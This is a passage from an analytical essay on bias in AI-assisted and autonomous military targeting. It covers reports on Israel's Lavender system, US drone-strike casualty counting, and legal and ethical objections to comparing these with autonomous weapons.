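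How much they decided is disputed. Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that about 90 per cent had been marked correctly. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. To confirm the identity of suspected junior militants, officers reportedly checked only that the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so if the target was a woman, the machine had probably made a mistake. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that telling a male voice from a female one does not take long. If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an assessment of the expected harm to bystanders.

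On this account, the reviewer confirmed only that a person on the list was male before approving him, though being male was not what put him there. Like the village rule that requires both the behaviour and a military-age man, this check removes women whom the software has flagged by mistake but does nothing for civilian men flagged in the same way. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants who had passed their phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check could not catch those mistakes, though it could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife. Age offered little protection either, since one source said that the system marked some minors and that being over 17 "was not a condition".

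The report also describes a looser standard of evidence, like the one in the village. B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, officers lowered the threshold, and Lavender began to return civil defence workers and police officers. The lower threshold applied to everyone, but because of the male check, the extra targets who got through were men.

Mislabelled training data may also have played a part. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the training examples. This made the software more likely to flag people whose phone use looked like that of a civilian employee. Rehak says the program used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers supply some confirmed cases and the software scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those cases. If the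 confirmed cases include the wrong people, the software will also give high scores to people who resemble them.

The reported error rate means that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked were not militants. That is different from marking one in ten civilians, which in the village made most of the flagged people civilians. B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. If the error rate held for all of them, it marked about 3,700 wrongly, but the rate probably rose whenever officers lowered the threshold. The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, a broader category than membership of its armed wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the developers, they might have counted a civil defence worker as correctly marked.

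Israel rejects this account. It told +972 that AI tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently examine each target. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) also told the Guardian, which published the allegations on the same day as +972, that they use no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack.

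The two accounts of the human check could both be accurate, because the IDF describes what its directives require, while the officers say what they did. Their accounts of the software conflict, and a lecture that Abraham cites makes the IDF's denial harder to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked the results and applied a threshold. He said that the military had used it in May 2021 and stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had software for scoring people, but it does not show how officers used such software after October 2023.

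The officers also disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One said the army carried out mass bombing of junior militants only in the first week or two of the war, about when others say it first approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another said the army began tracking everyone on those lists a few weeks into the war. Sources told Abraham that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for attacks on their homes.

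Later work has added criticism but little independent measurement. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, cautioned that outsiders could not fully judge the claims, including +972's, without access to the systems. Woodcock and Rehak rely on journalists for much of what they know about the data behind Lavender, so their study does not independently confirm the facts.

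In September 2026 a documentary film added testimony from 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about the film, its directors Abraham and Szor (2026) write that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the house. Checking a person's sex would not catch that error of location. The soldiers are anonymous, and some of their testimony had already appeared in articles by Abraham, the journalist who first reported on Lavender. The 90 per cent figure still comes only from the officers who spoke to him, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of Lavender's mistakes by sex or age.

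## Do the objections to the comparison succeed?

There are six main objections to using US drone strikes as a precedent for autonomous weapons. Some only narrow the campaigners' argument, while others remove part of it.

### Counting is not targeting

A wrong entry in a casualty record does not kill anyone, and an official who distorts the count to avoid embarrassment might still insist on good evidence before a strike. The Pentagon also distinguishes between counting casualties and choosing targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites its Law of War Manual, under which being a military-aged male is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack.

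Moyes, writing for Article 36, raised a question about the step from counting casualties to choosing targets. One answer, from the manual, is that an attack has to meet legal tests that a casualty record does not. But the manual is a Pentagon document, and the CIA carried out the strikes in Pakistan.

The count itself can also do harm. Acheson, Moyes and Nash argue in *Sex and Drone Strikes* that recording a man as a militant because of his sex presents his death as just without adequate evidence, and could deny people a legal remedy. Counting and targeting would be harder to separate with an autonomous weapon. If a military took a match with the target profile as proof that the dead person was a combatant, it would be justifying the strike with the same match that triggered it.

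The objection rules out any claim that the US record shows officials targeting men because they were men, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that officials were willing to presume guilt when outsiders could not check.

### A machine's rules could be stricter

People made the decisions in the drone strikes, so the record might count in favour of machines. The US signatures are still secret and may never have been precise, but a target profile has to be definite before a weapon can use it, so engineers can test it on thousands of images before anyone fires. In a 2019 statement quoted by Article 36, Britain made the broader claim to the CCW experts that emerging technology could ease concerns about explosive weapons in towns by improving military decisions and allowing smaller, more precise weapons. Sari describes programming a weapon with an especially strict rule, to break off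 whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) replies that an autonomous weapon has no operator who might recognise a bias and override it, so the weapon could keep repeating the error. The report accepts that human operators are biased too, but argues that they can learn to check their biases and can be held accountable for them.

A faulty target profile repeats the same mistake in every weapon that uses it, but engineers can also correct it in all of them at once. Suppose that a hundred drone crews each misjudge one civilian man in ten, and that a target profile has the same error rate. The number of mistakes is equal, but the crews' mistakes vary, while the profile's affect the same kind of man everywhere. Someone has to find the fault before engineers can correct it, and in the drone programme people did. The officials who complained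 did not stop the practice for years, but the public knows about it because they and others talked to reporters.

A definite profile is also not always readable. Moyes points out in the Article 36 paper that the features that set off a false alarm in machine-learning software may look nothing like the intended target to a human eye. Governments review the legality of their own new weapons, so outsiders may never see the results.

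Strict rules are also easy to relax. Sari notes that a weapon that avoided every risk to civilians would have limited military use, which gives commanders a reason to loosen the rules. Doing so might be simple with the Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets by camera. According to its manufacturer, the user's own policy determines whether the bomb may attack a different object when it cannot find the assigned one.

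Moyes also worries that if a weapon is meant to hold fire near civilians, commanders may be tempted to use it more often and in places they know less about. He suggests that they estimate civilian harm without relying on that feature.

The objection is right that the precedent is a human failure, and a tested, public rule would be better than a secret assumption. But the secrecy around the signatures the US used for drone strikes gives little reason to expect that governments would publish their target profiles.

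### Most fighters are men

Where nearly all fighters are men, being male is some evidence that a person is a fighter. In the village example, ignoring sex and age on principle would put 70 more civilians at risk without making any man safer.

*Sex and Drone Strikes* replies that an attacker may not choose targets by a trait those people cannot control, and it gives the same reply about conscription. That premise seems too broad. Children do not choose their age, yet hardly anyone would object to a weapon that spared people because they were children. Conscripts may have had no choice about serving, but the law still allows an enemy to attack them because they are soldiers. Both cases fit better with a narrower principle that a trait should not count as evidence against someone if it does not make them a fighter. This would forbid accepting weaker evidence against men than against women, but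 it might allow a weapon to use sex only to spare people, which the campaigners' wording rules out.

Even then, sparing women can leave men less protected. Suppose a commander refuses to use any profile that flags more than two civilians for each militant. In the village, the behaviour cue alone flags 5.4, so the commander does not use it and nobody dies. If the profile also excludes women, children and older men, the figure falls to 1.6 and the commander goes ahead. These exclusions therefore put 28 civilian men in danger.

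The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whom *Sex and Drone Strikes* cites, warns of a similar problem in the language of aid agencies and governments. When "women and children" comes to mean "civilians", people lose sight of civilian men. Carpenter also notes that forces use sex as a shortcut even where many fighters are women. The statistical argument is weak in those cases anyway.

The campaigners' reply is a good objection to treating maleness as evidence of militancy, but it does not show that every use of a person's sex in targeting is wrong. A profile that used sex only to spare people could be defensible if it made civilian men no more likely to be attacked than they would have been without it. The village example shows that this condition is harder to meet than it looks.

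### Most of these weapons attack objects

A weapon that targets radars does not use a person's sex to choose its targets. According to Sari, militaries have so far used automated weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. The best-known example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming threats. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles over an area listening for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, but aborts if the radar stops transmitting. The signal it detects is also what makes the radar a target. The SPICE-250 relies on looser proxies because it learns what a type of target looks like, but its targets are also objects.

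The evidence that any weapon now selects people as targets is weak. The case most often cited is the Turkish-made Kargu-2 attack drone, reportedly used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A United Nations panel said it had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari concludes that the panel's account does not establish that the drone carried out the whole target-selection process. The drone could still have matched what its sensors detected against a preloaded profile, but the "retreating forces" might have been people or vehicles.

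Anti-personnel mines attack people and fit Moyes's definition of a weapon with a target profile. Sari excludes them because they react to whoever disturbs them, without searching or choosing. Human Rights Watch writes that autonomous weapons "could also target people", which describes a danger more than a current practice. None of this shows that a weapon in service today searches for people and chooses among them. Some software, such as Lavender, does recommend people as targets, and Human Rights Watch argues that such tools rely on the same technology an autonomous weapon would need.

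The objection is therefore right about the present. It is weaker against the treaty that campaigners propose, which would ban weapons that target people and only regulate most others. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects can also be unclear. Human Rights Watch warns that a system looking for guns might mistake a disabled person's cane for one.

### Better data could remove the bias

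Engineers can measure a gap in error rates between groups, add more training examples of the groups the software handles badly, and test again. If bias is the reason for banning a weapon, that reason should disappear once the gap closes.

More data will not correct some errors. Human Rights Watch describes a scholar's test of an AI model that a weapon could use. The model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and adding data only increased its confidence. Collecting more data about marginalised people may also subject them to more surveillance. Records like those kept under the counting rule have a more basic problem, because extra video will not reveal who the unidentified dead were unless somebody investigates on the ground.

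Campaigners mainly reply that accuracy would not be enough. Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon would violate human dignity even if it made no errors, because it cannot grasp the value of a life, feels no compassion and treats people as data points. Moyes makes a similar argument in the Article 36 paper and applies it to soldiers as well as civilians. He treats bias as an additional problem, beyond reducing people to data.

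A sceptic might answer that artillery crews also kill people they never see, and that death by shellfire is not obviously more dignified. Human Rights Watch distinguishes the two cases because a human being has weighed the decision to fire the artillery and has to live with it. The remaining disagreement is over whether that person must consider the particular individual at the time of the attack, or only the likely victims before switching the weapon on. If considering the likely victims beforehand is enough, an accurate autonomous weapon might meet the requirement.

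Campaigners can consistently argue from both bias and dignity, but the drone record supports the bias argument better. The counting rule is evidence of bias and has little bearing on dignity. Signature strikes are closer to the campaigners' deeper complaint, because the attackers killed people they could not name for matching a pattern. But people chose those patterns and ordered the strikes, so the strikes cannot show what is distinctively wrong with leaving the choice to a machine. The precedent is unnecessary for someone who already accepts the dignity argument, and a person who rejects that argument could reasonably see bias as a fault to be fixed.

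### The drone record is not about race

The reported counting rule concerned sex, age and place, so the claim about racial bias needs other evidence. Human Rights Watch offers three kinds.

Human Rights Watch takes its evidence of recognition errors from civilian products. Besides the face-analysis results, it cites studies in which speech recognition worked "much more poorly" for Black speakers. It concludes that an autonomous weapon would put people of colour at greater risk of wrongful attack. That conclusion seems hasty, because a recognition failure can also protect someone from attack.

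It also points to bias in databases. If some groups are overrepresented in lists of criminals or combatants, software trained on those lists may flag more of their members, as predictive policing software has done. This mechanism is closer to how Lavender reportedly worked, and it does not depend on skin colour being visible in an image.

The third kind of evidence concerns who would use the weapons, and against whom. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, expects states to use them in policing and counterterrorism, where the victims are often people of colour and civilians in Muslim communities. This argument does not depend on a fault in the software. If a government used a weapon only in Pakistan, most of the people the weapon killed by mistake would be Pakistani, even if its error rate were the same for everyone.

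Whether race influenced where the United States struck cannot be determined from the drone record, so the objection succeeds against using the counting rule as evidence of racial bias. The database argument is strong enough without that evidence.

### What the law allows

Humanitarian law does not expressly prohibit using sex or race to identify combatants. Moyes notes this gap for wars between states in his paper for Article 36, though he thinks relying on such markers alone would not meet an attacker's legal obligations. This leaves open whether an attacker may use them alongside other evidence.

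Human Rights Watch argues that a weapon that misidentified men more often than women would violate the principle of non-discrimination, even if nobody intended the disparity. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may suspend some rights in an emergency, but not in ways that discriminate "solely" on grounds such as race or sex. Humanitarian law has its own version of the principle, a ban on "adverse distinction" that applies in every armed conflict.

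The ban's wording presents a difficulty. As Human Rights Watch quotes it, warring parties may distinguish between people only by "the urgency of their needs", which suits the care of prisoners and the wounded better than the choice of targets. Maya Brehm, a legal scholar quoted by Moyes, maintains that the principle still applies in armed conflict. She adds that Additional Protocol II, a treaty covering certain civil wars, extends the ban even to people taking a direct part in the fighting. The word "solely" in the Covenant is a separate problem, because a target profile could combine sex with behaviour.

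Sari provides a firmer argument that does not depend on discrimination. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari argues that this duty concerns the specific person or object under attack. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, for example, without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. By the same reasoning, an attacker can know that most fighters in a valley are men without knowing whether a particular man there is a fighter.

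Courts have taken a similar view. In the appeal of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the zone in which an attack took place did not make it lawful. They required attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants case by case, which is hard to reconcile with treating every man in a "strike zone" as a combatant. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of the person to be attacked.

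This focus on the individual matters because some states require little certainty that a target is lawful. Norway allows an attack if the person is more likely than not a lawful target. If 60 of the 100 men in a valley were fighters, any man there would meet that test on statistics alone. On Sari's reading, he would not be a verified target, because the attacker would know nothing about him in particular.

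Sari's argument only partly supports the campaigners. He finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification for humans, so a machine could lawfully do some of the verifying. A weapon that relied on a profile of "adult male" would fail his test, but one that could reliably check each individual might pass. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must make the legal assessments before they activate the weapon. Sari replies that people cannot verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. A few scholars accept both points and conclude that no autonomous weapon can be lawful.

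The United States is not bound by the Protocol, but its rules have moved closer to it. Until 2023 the Pentagon's position, set out in its manual, was that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Under the revised manual, commanders are to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts of the US Military Academy criticise the change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). They argue that it goes further than the Protocol, which applies the presumption only in cases of doubt, and that it is still unsettled whether the presumption is part of customary law.

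The manual still treats age and gender as potentially relevant, though not enough on their own. It is also unclear how strictly commanders now follow the manual. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Pete Hegseth has removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams whose job was to limit civilian harm.

Moyes has proposed a rule that would settle the question for autonomous weapons if states will not ban targeting people altogether. It would prohibit target profiles that categorise people "solely or partly" by age, race, gender or other social identities. Because of the word "partly", a military could not combine maleness with weak evidence of militancy. Read literally, the rule would also forbid a profile that used age to spare children.
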